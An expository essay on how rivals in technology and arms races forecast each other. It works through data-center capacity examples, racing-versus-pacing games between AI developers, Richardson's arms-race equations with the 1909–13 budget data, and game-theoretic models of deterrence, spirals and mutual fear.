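# How rivals in a technology race anticipate each other, and when this drives escalation

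## What it means for rivals to anticipate each other

In a technology race, firms or states try to develop or adopt a technology before their rivals do. Much of what they need takes years to build, so they commit money and staff early, based on where they expect their rivals to be by the time it is ready. In reflexive anticipation, each side acts on a forecast of the other's next step, knowing that the other is doing the same. The worry is that everyone spends more, rushes more and accepts more danger while their relative positions hardly change.

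Action and reaction is a simpler pattern, in which each side responds to what the other has already done. Robert McNamara, then US secretary of defense, described the nuclear build-up this way in a 1967 speech. A side that anticipates its rival, by contrast, can spend money to counter a program that does not exist yet, and doing so may give the rival a reason to start one.

### Two firms and two data centers

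Suppose two AI firms each need two years to build a data center. If one waits to see what the other opens before it starts building, it will be two years behind. Each must therefore base its plans on what it expects the other to have in two years.

In a hypothetical example, two firms would each build 100 megawatts of capacity for their own customers if they had no rival, and each adds half a megawatt for every megawatt it expects the other to have. The matching ratio, m, is the amount an actor adds for each unit it expects its rival to have, so here m is 0.5. A firm that ignores its rival builds 100 megawatts, and a firm that expects its rival to have 100 builds 150. If it expects the rival to reason the same way and build 150, it builds 175, and one more step of this reasoning gives 187.5. With further steps, the plans approach 200 megawatts, the level at which each firm builds exactly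 what the other expects.

An actor's order of anticipation is the number of steps of "they expect that we expect" it reasons through. The firm that builds 150 is at the first order because it forecasts its rival but does not suppose that the rival forecasts it. Reflexive anticipation in the strict sense starts at the second order. When m is one half, each further step adds less than the one before. When m is 1, the plans go 100, 200, 300 and keep rising. In Lewis Fry Richardson's arms-race equations, whether the race settles also depends on a ratio of this kind.

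Announcements feed into the forecasts. Say both firms plan 200 and A announces 260. B believes part of it, raises its forecast of A to 240, and so raises its own plan to 220. A can work this out, and its best plan is now 210 even if the announcement was mostly bluff. Both firms have spent more, and A, which wanted to look strong, has ended up slightly behind. (Soviet military theorists gave the name reflexive control to the deliberate shaping of an opponent's forecast.)

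The two-year delay forces the firms to forecast, but a delay does not always raise spending. *Time delays, competitive interdependence, and firm performance*, a study of how firms learn when results come late, concludes that delays can lead rivals as a group to invest less in costly head-to-head competition and perform better as a result.

Managers do not necessarily reason this way at all. *Competitive Reactions and Modes of Competitive Reasoning* (Urbany, Montgomery and Moore, 2001) collected managers' accounts of past and future decisions to see whether they ignored competitors, extrapolated competitors' recent behavior, or tried to predict how competitors would react to their own moves. The last was surprisingly rare. In *Reasoning About Competitive Reactions*, a later version of the work, experienced managers and specialists in competitive intelligence attributed this to low expected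 returns more than to the effort required. A handful of AI firms that watch each other closely and commit billions at a time have better reasons to try. Still, the finding is a reason not to assume a high order of anticipation just because a model needs one. Experiments on "level-k" reasoning are also relevant here because they estimate the order people actually use.

Rivals can also escalate through small advances. If B adds ten megawatts, A can match them cheaply, and the cost looks trivial beside the risk of falling behind. But A can infer very little about B's final aim from such a small step. B may stop there or continue to 400, and A has to plan for both. A single jump to 400 would at least make B's aim clear, and A might then give up or ask for talks. A long run of small steps offers no obvious point at which to do either. The political scientist Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under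 the Security Dilemma*, quotes the British statesman Arthur Balfour on a similar drift in territory. Balfour complained that every five years or so he heard of a new sphere that Britain had to guard to protect the gateways of India, and that the gateways kept getting further from India.

### What inflates, and what escalates

In an inflationary dynamic, all rivals' spending, input prices, claims or tolerated risk rise, but their relative positions barely change. In the data center example, both firms spend more, yet each has the same share of capacity at 200 megawatts each as at 100. Input prices can rise even when capacity does not, because both firms bid for the same chips, electrical equipment and engineers. If suppliers cannot expand quickly, both firms pay more for about the same quantity. Claims inflate when each side discounts the other's announcements, because a firm then has to announce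 more to have the same effect.

Tolerated risk is harder to observe, because it mostly consists of things left undone. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) warns that militaries may cut short the testing of AI systems if they believe they are in a race. Its example of haste is the V-22 Osprey, an American tiltrotor aircraft. Under schedule pressure, the program carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 people in April 2000. The program's manager blamed a funding deadline. The example shows how schedule pressure can reduce testing, but it involves no rival and so doesn't show how often rivalry creates that pressure.

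Escalation is a series of moves by rivals that each raise the stakes or the danger above the last. Two firms can double their budgets for years without either threatening the other, and danger can grow while budgets barely move. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* describes militaries that hand more decisions to machines to keep up with an enemy's speed, until commanders can no longer control or end the fighting. High-speed trading has contributed to sudden crashes in financial markets in a similar way, but a regulator can halt trading for everyone at once, and states have no such regulator above them.

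Ordinary useful competition is also easy to mistake for an inflationary dynamic. If customers want the extra 200 megawatts, the two firms have done something worthwhile even though their shares have not changed. Unchanged positions are therefore a reason to check for waste, which depends on what the added effort yields for the rivals and everyone else, and on what it puts at risk.

### Two games

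We can use game theory to describe when a forecast matters. An actor's best response is the choice that benefits it most, given what the others do. In an equilibrium, every actor's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no actor gains by changing its choice alone.

In these games, two developers, A and B, each choose between racing (developing at full speed) and pacing (developing only as fast as safety work can keep up). Each cell in the tables lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better. The first game is the prisoner's dilemma.

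| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by pacing. Racing is better by one point either way, so A doesn't need to predict what B will do. The only equilibrium is that both race, although both would prefer that both pace.

The stag hunt is named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though any of them can leave to chase a rabbit. In this game, each side will restrain itself if the other does too.

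| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Now pacing is the best response to pacing, and racing is the best response to racing, so the game has two equilibria. A's choice depends on how likely A thinks B is to pace. If A gives this probability p, pacing has an expected value of 4p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 3p, and racing has an expected value of 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Pacing is better when p is above one half. If falling behind would be a disaster, so that A gets −5 instead of 1 for pacing alone, pacing is better only when p is above seven eighths. Neither side has become more aggressive, and both still prefer mutual restraint, but a 15 percent chance that B will race is enough to make A race. B can make the same calculation, so B has to estimate how confident A is, which requires higher orders of anticipation.

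Jervis compared these two games to explain why states that are satisfied with the status quo may still arm, and identified the fear of being exploited as the strongest force. The prisoner's dilemma also changes when it is repeated. If the players expect to meet indefinitely, one player's restraint can encourage the other's later, so forecasts matter in the repeated game too.

In a British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints in part, an official fills in such a table to decide whether Britain should build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built, it would gain a considerable defensive advantage. If only Russia built, Britain would be much worse off. If both built, Britain would have "spent a good deal of money and be no better off". The official concluded in favor of building. As Jervis points out, the memorandum never mentioned the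 fourth possibility, that neither side would build. Without the payoff for that outcome, an analyst cannot tell a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma.

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed, but said that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Taken at face value, these are stag-hunt preferences, though an executive who meant to race regardless would lose little by giving the same answer. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange and builds a model in which the game the firms play depends on the level of danger. While the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from further development, a firm carries on whatever its rival does. Once the risk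 is high enough, it prefers to stop if and only if its rival stops. As the danger grows, the firms' forecasts of each other can therefore go from having no effect on their choices to deciding the outcome.

Sometimes a side can avoid forecasting altogether. Jervis observes that a state that can survive being cheated need not choose at the same moment as its rival; it can wait to see what the rival does and then respond. Opponents of a crash program for the hydrogen bomb thought the United States had such a margin, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would be a catastrophe. Waiting also requires transparency, meaning that a side can quickly and reliably observe its rival's progress or decision to stop. A side can rely on reacting to its rival when lead times are short, margins are wide and transparency is good. The data-center firms fail to meet at least the first condition, because their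 lead times are long.

The stag hunt is a case of strategic complements, meaning that more effort by one rival makes more effort by the other worthwhile. In the table, racing instead of pacing lowers A's payoff by one point if B paces and raises it by one point if B races. The term "strategic complements" comes from *Multimarket Oligopoly*, by the economists Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, which contrasts them with strategic substitutes, where more effort by one rival makes the other do less.

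Two experiments tested whether real firms' decisions are complements, so that each firm adopts more technology when it expects its rivals to. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, ran theirs within a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms. They asked firms what share of competitors already used AI and robotics, told a random half the true figures, and then asked about their plans. Firms underestimated the share by 24.6 percentage points on average. Each extra point of adoption that a firm expected among its competitors raised its own intended adoption of robotics by 0.704 points. The effect on AI adoption was not significant, though the sample could not rule out a modest one. Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Innovation without Borders*, ran a similar test on 3,300 firms in twelve EU countries. They did find an effect on AI investment, of 0.570 points for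 each point expected of firms in the same country, but no significant effect for firms abroad.

Both figures work like matching ratios below 1, at which plans climb and then settle. But they describe firms that buy technology, and developers at the frontier may respond quite differently. A firm may also follow its competitors either because it fears falling behind or because it takes their adoption as a sign that robots are profitable. Cullen and colleagues still saw effects in concentrated markets and among firms with high markups, where competitive pressure should be weaker. They infer that learning explains some of the effect, and that portion is ordinary diffusion of a useful technology.

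### Security dilemmas, arms races and technology races

In a security dilemma, the steps one side takes to make itself safer make the other less safe. Jervis's main example is the British navy. Britain needed a fleet to keep its shipping lanes open, but a fleet able to do that could also raid any coast, cut off trade and isolate colonies. Between the wars, Ramsay MacDonald assured the Japanese that "Nobody wanted Japan to be insecure". He may well have meant it, but what the fleet could do threatened Japan regardless of what Britain wanted. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* adds a qualification from the political scientist Charles Glaser that making a rival less safe may even deter an attack, and is a loss only when the rival's response cancels the gain or leaves both sides worse off.

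The term "arms race" is narrower. Huntington (1958), in *Arms Races*, defines it as a competitive build-up of armaments in peacetime by two states or coalitions, out of conflicting purposes or mutual fear. Because he requires interaction between rivals, he does not count the American naval expansion of the 1880s and 1890s, which apparently had nothing to do with any other power. In 1979 Michael Wallace proposed a numerical test: military spending must grow by more than 10 percent a year, compared with the usual 4 to 5 percent, because of the rivalry itself. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* applies this test to military AI, which fails it, with estimated American spending of $5 billion in fiscal 2020, or about 0.7 percent of the defense budget. That estimate is old, and a new one could change the result. People will probably keep using the phrase either way because, as *AI and Arms Races*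 from the Washington think tank CEPA notes, those who declare an arms race usually want something, often more spending.

The term "technology race" fits AI better than "arms race" because AI is a general-purpose technology with mostly civilian uses. Countries can also gain from such a technology in absolute terms, not only relative to their rivals. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany, which industrialized early, but rose by only 7 percent in Russia. A technology race may or may not include an arms race or a security dilemma.

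Reflexive anticipation differs from what the investor George Soros calls reflexivity. In *Fallibility, Reflexivity, and the Human Uncertainty Principle*, Soros (2014) describes a loop in which people's imperfect views of a situation change the situation itself. For example, investors who believe that markets are efficient invest differently, which alters the markets. Soros holds that reflexivity requires error. Reflexive anticipation involves a few identifiable rivals who forecast each other's moves, and it can lead them to escalate even when every forecast is correct.

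### Kinds of evidence

A mathematical model can prove that racing follows from certain payoffs and beliefs, but not that a given firm or government has them. In laboratory experiments, with people or language models as players, researchers can change one belief at a time and watch the effect, but the stakes are small and the setting is artificial. The survey experiments on European firms come closer to real decisions, but they record the firms' plans rather than their purchases.

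Statistics of military spending cover many states over many decades, but two budgets can rise together because both states fear a third, or because both economies are growing, without either government reacting to the other. Archives are the best source for what leaders expected and whether they were right, since historians can sometimes read both sides' papers, but historians tend to study the dramatic races. When AI firms and governments act today, the dates and sums involved are often public within days, but their internal forecasts seldom are. Executives and officials who talk about a race are also addressing investors, voters and regulators.

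## Arms-race equations with and without forecasting

Lewis Fry Richardson (1881–1953) was an English physicist and a Quaker who pioneered the mathematical forecasting of weather. While serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War, he began to write equations for the causes of war as well. His model of an arms race has two sides, A and B, with arms x and y. It gives the speed at which each side's arms change:

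dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The term ky is A's reaction to B's arms. The term −ax stands for what Richardson called fatigue and expense, which hold A back more as its own arms grow. The constant g is A's grievance, which makes A arm even if B has no arms, and it is negative if A is content. B's equation has the same three parts. Neither equation contains a forecast, because each side responds only to the arms the other has now.

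Richardson did not fix what x and y measure. *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model* (Smith, 2020) points out that they could be budgets, warships or even hostility, and that the coefficient a could represent exhaustion, bureaucratic inertia or the speed at which a country moves toward a target. This flexibility lets the model fit many situations, but it also makes it hard to say what evidence would refute the model.

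### When the race settles

A's arms stop changing when ky − ax + g = 0, or x = g/a + (k/a)y. A wants k/a more units for every unit that B has, so k/a is A's matching ratio, and B's is l/b. If A adds one unit, B eventually responds with l/b units, and A responds to those with k/a times as many, or kl/ab. If kl/ab is below 1, each round is smaller than the last and the race settles, so the stability condition is ab > kl.

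The lecture notes *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* derive the same condition formally. If X and Y are the distances of the two sides from their resting levels, the grievance terms cancel, leaving dX/dt = kY − aX and dY/dt = lX − bY. The solutions grow or shrink at rates λ that satisfy λ² + (a + b)λ + (ab − kl) = 0. Its two roots are always real, with sum −(a + b) and product ab − kl. If ab > kl, both roots are negative and the distances shrink toward zero. If ab < kl, one root is positive and arms move away from the resting point exponentially.

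As an example of such a reaction, Smith gives Britain's policy before the First World War of keeping a fleet as large as the next two navies combined. This gave Britain a matching ratio of 1 toward those two navies together. The race would still have settled if the two had together added only half a ship for each British ship, because the condition for settling depends on the product of the two ratios. The condition is harder to meet with more rivals. If each of three countries adds 0.6 units for every unit that each of the others has, a race between any two of them would settle, but a race among all three would not, because each would add 1.2 units whenever its two rivals added one apiece.

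The grievances, g and h, affect where a race settles, but not whether it settles. If both sides scrap their arms while g and h are still positive, they start building again at once. Even two contented sides can race if ab < kl and they start above the resting point. Richardson suspected that much of what people condemned as aggressive intent was defensiveness, meaning a high k or l rather than a high g or h.

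Richardson also tried a version in which A responds to the difference between B's arms and its own, K(y − x). A's matching ratio is then K/(K + a), which is always below 1, so a race between sides that only want to catch up always settles. He rejected this version as inadequate because arms races do occur, though he did not doubt that rivalry had some effect.

### The arms race of 1909–13

Richardson tested the model on the defense budgets of France and Russia on one side and Germany and Austria-Hungary on the other. Rivals also trade and correspond while they threaten each other, so Richardson (1938), in *The Arms Race of 1909–13*, redefined x as threats minus cooperation. He measured threats by defense budgets and cooperation by exports, which he assumed stayed constant. Because the alliances were of similar size, he gave them equal coefficients, k = l and a = b. Adding the two equations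 then implies that a plot of the yearly increase in combined spending against combined spending should be a straight line with slope k − a.

The table groups the country figures in *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* by alliance, in millions of pounds.

| Year | France and Russia | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Combined | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1909 | 115.3 | 83.9 | 199.2 | |
| 1910 | 119.4 | 85.4 | 204.8 | 5.6 |
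| 1911 | 127.8 | 87.1 | 214.9 | 10.1 |
| 1912 | 145.0 | 93.7 | 238.7 | 23.8 |
| 1913 | 166.7 | 122.3 | 289.0 | 50.3 |

A line with a slope of about 0.73 per year comes within £1 million of all four increases. The positive slope means that k is larger than a, which is the unstable case. The line meets zero growth at about £195 million. Spending was already £199 million in 1909, and the excess over that level roughly doubled every year, from £4 million to 10, 20, 44 and 94. Richardson put the crossing point at £194 million and interpreted it as the amount of defense spending that goodwill between the alliances could have offset.

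The fit surprised Richardson too. Futility Closet's *The Tipping Point* (2016) quotes his remark that foreign politics then had a machine-like quality, somewhere between "the predictability of the moon and the freedom of an unmarried young man".

Four points on a smoothly rising curve are weak evidence, however. As Smith notes, pressures inside each country could produce the same exponential growth.

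The model fits the two alliances' separate budgets less well than their total. If both alliances have the same coefficients, subtracting one equation from the other implies that the wider one alliance's lead is, the more slowly it should widen. Instead, the Franco-Russian lead widened faster each year for three years, by £2.6 million, £6.7 million and then £10.6 million. It shrank by £6.9 million in 1913, when Germany's budget jumped from £68.2 million to £95.4 million. The assumption of equal coefficients may be at fault rather than the equations themselves. But the straight line describes only the total, so it cannot show that either alliance was responding to the other.

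### Three ways to forecast a rival

The effect of forecasting is easier to see in a yearly version of the model. Each year, each side builds up to a level of g plus m times the level it expects its rival to have, where the matching ratio m corresponds to k/a. The rule and its numbers were devised for this illustration and don't come from a published model.

If g is 1, a side with no rival has one unit. Arms stop changing when each side has exactly what the other expects, which means x = 1 + mx, or x = 1/(1 − m). They settle at 2 if m = 0.5 and at 10 if m = 0.9. If m is 1 or more, they cannot settle at any level.

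Suppose both sides start with nothing and simply react, each expecting the other to stay at last year's level. In the first year, each builds 1. In the second, each sees that the other has 1 and builds 1 + m, and so on down the table.

| Year, if sides react | Order of anticipation that gives the same plan at once | m = 0.5 | m = 0.9 | m = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2 |
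| 3 | 2 | 1.75 | 2.71 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 1.875 | 3.44 | 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.94 | 4.10 | 5 |
| Limit | | 2 | 10 | none |

The same figures also describe a side that reasons ahead. With m = 0.5, they are the two data-center firms' plans in hundreds of megawatts, starting from a firm that ignores its rival (order zero). Each additional order of anticipation changes a plan as much as another year of reaction would. A side that forecasts correctly moves to the limit immediately.

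Correct anticipation therefore changes how soon this race reaches its limit, but not the limit itself. The difference is small when m = 0.5, since sides that only react come within 1 percent of the limit in seven years. When m = 0.9 they take 44 years, while two sides that forecast each other correctly go from nothing to the full 10 units in the first year, without any provocation visible to an outsider. The jump is smaller if their reasoning is limited. At the second order, each side plans 2.71 units instead of 10.

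If m is 1 or more, the plans have no final level that a correct forecaster could move to at once. They keep rising until something outside the rule, such as a budget limit, stops them.

Each side may also forecast by extending the latest trend, expecting its rival's last increase to repeat t times. If t = 1 and B has just gone from 2 to 2.2, A expects 2.4. Identical rivals that forecast this way can still reach a stable level. With m = 0.5 and t = 1, for example, two sides that start from zero overshoot to 2.5 and then settle at 2.

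The outcome is different if the two sides start unequal. In the next table, both were at 2 until A rose to 2.2, perhaps by accident. Everything else is the same, with m = 0.5 throughout and t = 1 for the sides that extrapolate.

| Year | Reacting: A | Reacting: B | Extrapolating: A | Extrapolating: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 2.00 | 2.10 | 2.00 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 2.05 | 2.00 | 2.20 | 1.90 |
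| 4 | 2.00 | 2.03 | 1.80 | 2.20 |
| 5 | 2.01 | 2.00 | 2.25 | 1.70 |
| 6 | 2.00 | 2.01 | 1.60 | 2.35 |
| 7 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.48 |
| 8 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.30 | 2.70 |

The reacting sides return to 2 within a few years, and sides that forecast correctly would do so in year 2. The extrapolating sides overtake each other by growing margins, because A sees B rising and builds up, expecting B to rise further, while B sees A falling and cuts back.

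If B led by D the year before last and A led by D last year, B now expects A to lead by D plus t times the swing of 2D, and A expects the reverse. Next year B therefore leads by m(1 + 2t)D. The gap shrinks, and the race settles instead of leapfrogging, only if m(1 + 2t) is below 1. Solving the full equations gives the same condition. With m = 0.5 and t = 1, m(1 + 2t) is 1.5, and in the long run the gap grows by about 37 percent a year. With m = 0.5, any t of one half or more prevents the race from settling. With m = 0.9 the limit is about one-eighteenth, so even slight extrapolation can prevent a race from settling when it would have settled through reaction alone.

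The combined total stays close to 4 while the relative positions swing, so the leapfrogging is not inflationary. It requires both sides to cut as readily as they build. If neither ever scrapped anything, both would stop at 2.2 in year 2. The example therefore suits annual budgets or orders better than stocks of finished weapons or data centers.

*Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) describes a similar contrast in a fuller model, where each country divides its national product between consumption and weapons. The equilibrium is stable if both countries are myopic, but it may not be stable if they use current weapons levels and rates of change to predict future levels.

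Late information can also keep a race from settling. Faria and Martynyuk (2026), in *Stability analysis of Richardson models with delay for confrontation between two countries*, prove that even when ab > kl, arms settle only if the reaction delay is below a threshold. They also show that an earlier estimate of this threshold was three times too high. With a = b = 1 and k = l = 0.5 per year, their formula gives a threshold of a little over one year, which is less than the two years it takes to build the data centers in the earlier example. But in their model, each side responds late to its own arms as well as to its rival's. If only the information about the rival is late, the race settles whenever ab > kl, however long the delay.

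### Deterrence, stockpiles and estimates

Richardson did not explain where the matching ratio comes from. Brito and Intriligator connected the demand for nuclear missiles to what the missiles would do in a war. In their model, a missile can destroy enemy missiles or cause casualties in cities, and military planners choose the targets and rates of fire. An attacker that strikes both kinds of target fires at missiles first and switches only once, to cities.

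A simple example shows how this produces a matching ratio. Suppose a country feels safe if 100 of its missiles would survive the enemy firing all of its missiles at them, and each attacking missile destroys half a missile on average. The country then needs 100 missiles plus half the enemy's number. This is the yearly rule again, with g = 100 and m = 0.5, and two such countries settle at 200 missiles each. Here m depends on the accuracy of the weapons and need not reflect fear or habit. If each attacking missile destroyed 0.9 missiles, the countries would need 1,000 each. If it destroyed one or more, as a missile with several warheads might, no equal stockpiles would make both countries safe.

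*Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?* (Intriligator and Brito, 1984) shows that an arms race can lead to war or to peace, depending on the weapons each side has at the start and at the end. The same is true of a race to disarm. In the paper's example, two countries that go from 50 missiles each to 250 each end up safe, because 125 of either side's missiles would survive an attack. But if one country reaches 300 while the other is still at 150, the weaker side could lose all its missiles in a first strike. Cutting from 250 each to 50 each would also leave both exposed.

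Intriligator and Brito also apply their framework to a race in weapon quality, and find that it can make crises less stable. If missile accuracy in their example rose from 0.5 to 0.9, with 250 missiles on each side, only 25 of a side's missiles would survive an attack, so both sides would have a reason to fire first in a crisis. Their more reassuring result, that building up arms can bring peace, depends heavily on their assumptions. Most alternative models by other researchers suggest that arms races are unlikely to produce a stable peace, and that mutual cuts to moderate levels would not make war more likely.

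As Smith recounts, the same two economists argued in 1999 that new military technologies might make Richardson's approach obsolete. His equations implicitly assume constant or declining returns to effort. With increasing returns, the leader's advantage in its chosen technology is self-reinforcing, and weaker rivals have a reason to switch to a different one. There may also be more than one equilibrium, in which case arms control could move the rivals from one with high arms levels to one with low levels.

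All of these models assume that each side knows how strong its rival is. *A mathematical model of arm races* (2025) drops this assumption by adding "estimated military strength" to the model, so that the competitors' true and estimated strengths evolve together. Under the yearly rule, if each side overestimates the other by 20 percent, a matching ratio of 0.5 behaves like 0.6, and arms settle at 2.5 instead of 2. A ratio of 0.9 behaves like 1.08, and arms grow without limit instead of settling at 10. By contrast, an error of fixed size, say one unit too many every year, raises the resting level but can't make a stable race unstable. Hence secrecy is most dangerous when it leads rivals to overestimate each other in proportion to the strength they see.

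*Richardson Arms Model under with Partially Unknown Parameters* (Nakonechnyi, Kapustian and Shakotko, 2026) extends the equations to the case where the analyst does not know the coefficients either.

### What people would do without thinking

The main objection to Richardson's equations is that governments have goals and can see what is happening to them. Richardson conceded much of this. In a passage that Smith quotes, he wrote that the equations merely describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". He believed that people often didn't stop to think, and Faria and Martynyuk quote his view that fixed traditions and mechanical instincts guide them. Richardson (1951), in *Could an Arms-Race End Without Fighting?*, adds that large groups behave more regularly than individuals, so treating them as deterministic is instructive, "provided that we remember that such a treatment is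 a caricature". On this view, the equations show where a race will go if nobody intervenes.

Other researchers put the thinking in. Gillespie, Zinnes and colleagues gave each nation an explicit goal drawn from balance-of-power theory and calculated the best armaments policy for reaching it, with the American-Soviet and Arab-Israeli races among their examples. Intriligator had already derived equations of Richardson's type from the optimal strategies of countries in a nuclear war. Sides that calculate carefully can therefore behave as the equations describe, and a good fit to the data doesn't show that nobody was thinking. (Statistical tests of rational expectations try to separate the two.)

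Models without forecasting are still used. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) draws on Richardson to model a race between attackers and defenders, and holds each side's actions constant while its capabilities accumulate.

A more radical criticism is that rivals hardly react to each other at all. Smith cites Dieter Senghaas, who considered the action-reaction account of how countries acquire weapons "at least highly dubious, if not completely false". Senghaas attributed arms races to the internal demands of each country's armaments policy. If Senghaas is right, the matching ratio is near zero and better forecasts of the rival would change little.

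If the ratio is substantial, what a government that thinks ahead would do depends on how large the ratio is. Below 1, correct forecasts take both sides to the same level that reaction would have reached. At 1 or above, the government can see that matching its rival would never end, so it has good reason to look for another option. But the equations don't include offers, threats, agreements or decisions to go to war. They also leave out private information, such as a government's knowledge of its own intentions, which requires game theory to model.

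## Game theory of mutual fear

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling imagines going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting an armed burglar. Both men would prefer that the burglar just leave. But neither can be sure what the other intends, so either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is. Schelling was mainly concerned with surprise attack between nuclear powers, and he asked whether a slight temptation to strike first, too weak to start a war by itself, could grow through such guesses until both sides struck.

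Thomas Schelling found that mutual fear of attack could not build up gradually if both sides calculated rationally and knew the risks. In his example, each side gets 1 if neither attacks, 0.5 if it attacks alone, −0.5 if only its rival attacks, and 0 if both attack. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it should not, through error or irrationality. If that chance is 20 percent for both, holding back is worth 0.64 and attacking 0.4, so neither chooses to attack. Both sides can work this out, so fear of the other's fear adds nothing, and the risk from each stays at 20 percent. If the chance is 80 percent for both, holding back is worth 0.04 and attacking 0.1, so both attack at once. Both attack whenever the chance is above 50 percent for at least one side.

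The risk of attack grows by degrees when fear makes mistakes more likely. Schelling's example is a warning system that can mistake a seagull for a bomber, or a bomber for a seagull. A side that becomes more afraid makes its system more sensitive, which causes more false alarms and makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its rival then has a reason to do the same. Both would be better off with less sensitive systems, but neither wants to be the only one to reduce sensitivity. In some cases, a side can even benefit from reducing its own ability to achieve surprise or improving its rival's alarms. In Schelling's analogy, two distrustful business partners keep separate padlocks on their vault, and if one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

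### Spirals, deterrence and signals

Whether a government should be tough or conciliatory depends on why its rival is arming, and Jervis contrasted two models of the rival's motives. In the spiral model, the rival is content with what it has but afraid, so toughness frightens it into arming further. In the deterrence model, the rival wants to expand, so concessions encourage it to ask for more. As Baliga and Sjöström recall in *Arms Races and Negotiations* (2004), American supporters of the spiral model wanted to reassure the Soviet Union, while supporters of the deterrence model wanted to be tough with it. A Soviet build-up was consistent with both models, so each camp could take it as confirmation.

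Jervis blamed spirals partly on leaders who did not understand them, but spirals can also occur without misunderstanding. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a state may knowingly enter a security dilemma because it sees no other way to be safe.

*Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (Kydd, 1997) shows that rivals can grow more suspicious of each other without any psychological bias. In the model, a state is either greedy or peaceful, meaning interested only in security, and its private information about its rival makes it either trusting or fearful. Suppose, with invented numbers, that A gives B a 20 percent chance of being greedy, a 30 percent chance of being peaceful but fearful, and a 50 percent chance of being peaceful and trusting. Only greedy and fearful states build weapons. If B builds, A can rule out that B is peaceful and trusting, so the chance that B is greedy rises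 from 20 to 40 percent. A has made no error, even though B may have built only out of fear.

By the same reasoning, B's restraint can reassure A. In this example, if B doesn't build, A can conclude that B is not greedy. Kydd found that weak states, and states that stand to lose a lot from arms races and wars, are especially likely to hold back in order to show that they are peaceful. The gesture has to be risky enough that a greedy state won't copy it, but not so risky that a peaceful state can't make it.

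Kydd later concluded that tragic spirals between states that want only security are probably a small share of conflicts, especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2023), in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, accept this for a single encounter but not for a long rivalry in which each side can misread the other without the other knowing. Suppose A holds back, but B mistakes its move for an aggressive one and retaliates. A, unaware of the mistake, sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates too, which B takes as confirmation that A is aggressive. They find that peaceful states can fight with substantial probability even when the chance of any one misperception is close to zero. One of their examples is Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as speaker of the US House of Representatives, which most Americans saw as consistent with the status quo and China saw as a major escalation.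 The example shows that two sides can read the same act differently, but not how often this starts a spiral.

### How a small risk can make everyone arm

Kydd's model has only a few types of state, so if greedy ones are rare enough, the others have no reason to arm. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, willingness to arm varies continuously. Even a very small chance that a rival is set on arming can then lead the most willing of the other states to arm out of fear, which gives slightly less willing states a reason to arm too.

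In this example, two sides decide at the same moment whether to arm. Before any costs, each side gets 0 if both arm or neither does. If only one arms, it gains 1 and the other loses 10. Arming has a cost, c, which may be financial, political or moral, and each side knows only its own. If p is the chance that the rival arms, arming is worth 1 − p − c on average, and not arming is worth −10p. A side therefore arms if c is at most 1 + 9p.

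A side with a cost below 1 will arm regardless of what it expects its rival to do. All other sides do best when neither side arms. Even the aggressive types prefer mutual restraint to both sides arming.

Suppose each side's cost of arming is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 9. A side that ignores its rival arms only if its cost is at most 1, which is true of one type in nine. At the first order of anticipation, a side allows for this one-in-nine chance that its rival arms, and so arms if its own cost is at most 2. At the second order, it expects its rival to reason this way, so the chance that the rival arms rises to two-ninths and the threshold rises to 3. The threshold climbs by 1 at each order until, at the eighth, everyone arms. If costs can instead fall anywhere from 0 to 18, low-cost types are rarer and the threshold never passes 2, so only one type in nine arms.

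| Order of anticipation | Costs 0 to 9: arms if cost is at most | Share that arms | Costs 0 to 18: arms if cost is at most | Share that arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 11% | 1 | 6% |
| 1 | 2 | 22% | 1.5 | 8% |
| 2 | 3 | 33% | 1.75 | 10% |
| 3 | 4 | 44% | 1.875 | 10% |
| 8 | 9 | 100% | 2.00 | 11% |

The thresholds follow the same rule as the yearly arms race in the section on Richardson, with a matching ratio of 1 in the narrow range and 0.5 in the wide one. In the wide range, even panic corrects itself. A side that is sure its rival will arm has a threshold of 10, but its rival can work out that only ten types in eighteen would then arm, and further reasoning brings the threshold down to 6, 4, 3 and finally 2. (The wide range departs from the paper, which assumes that every type would arm if it were sure its rival would. Here, types with costs above 10 would not.)

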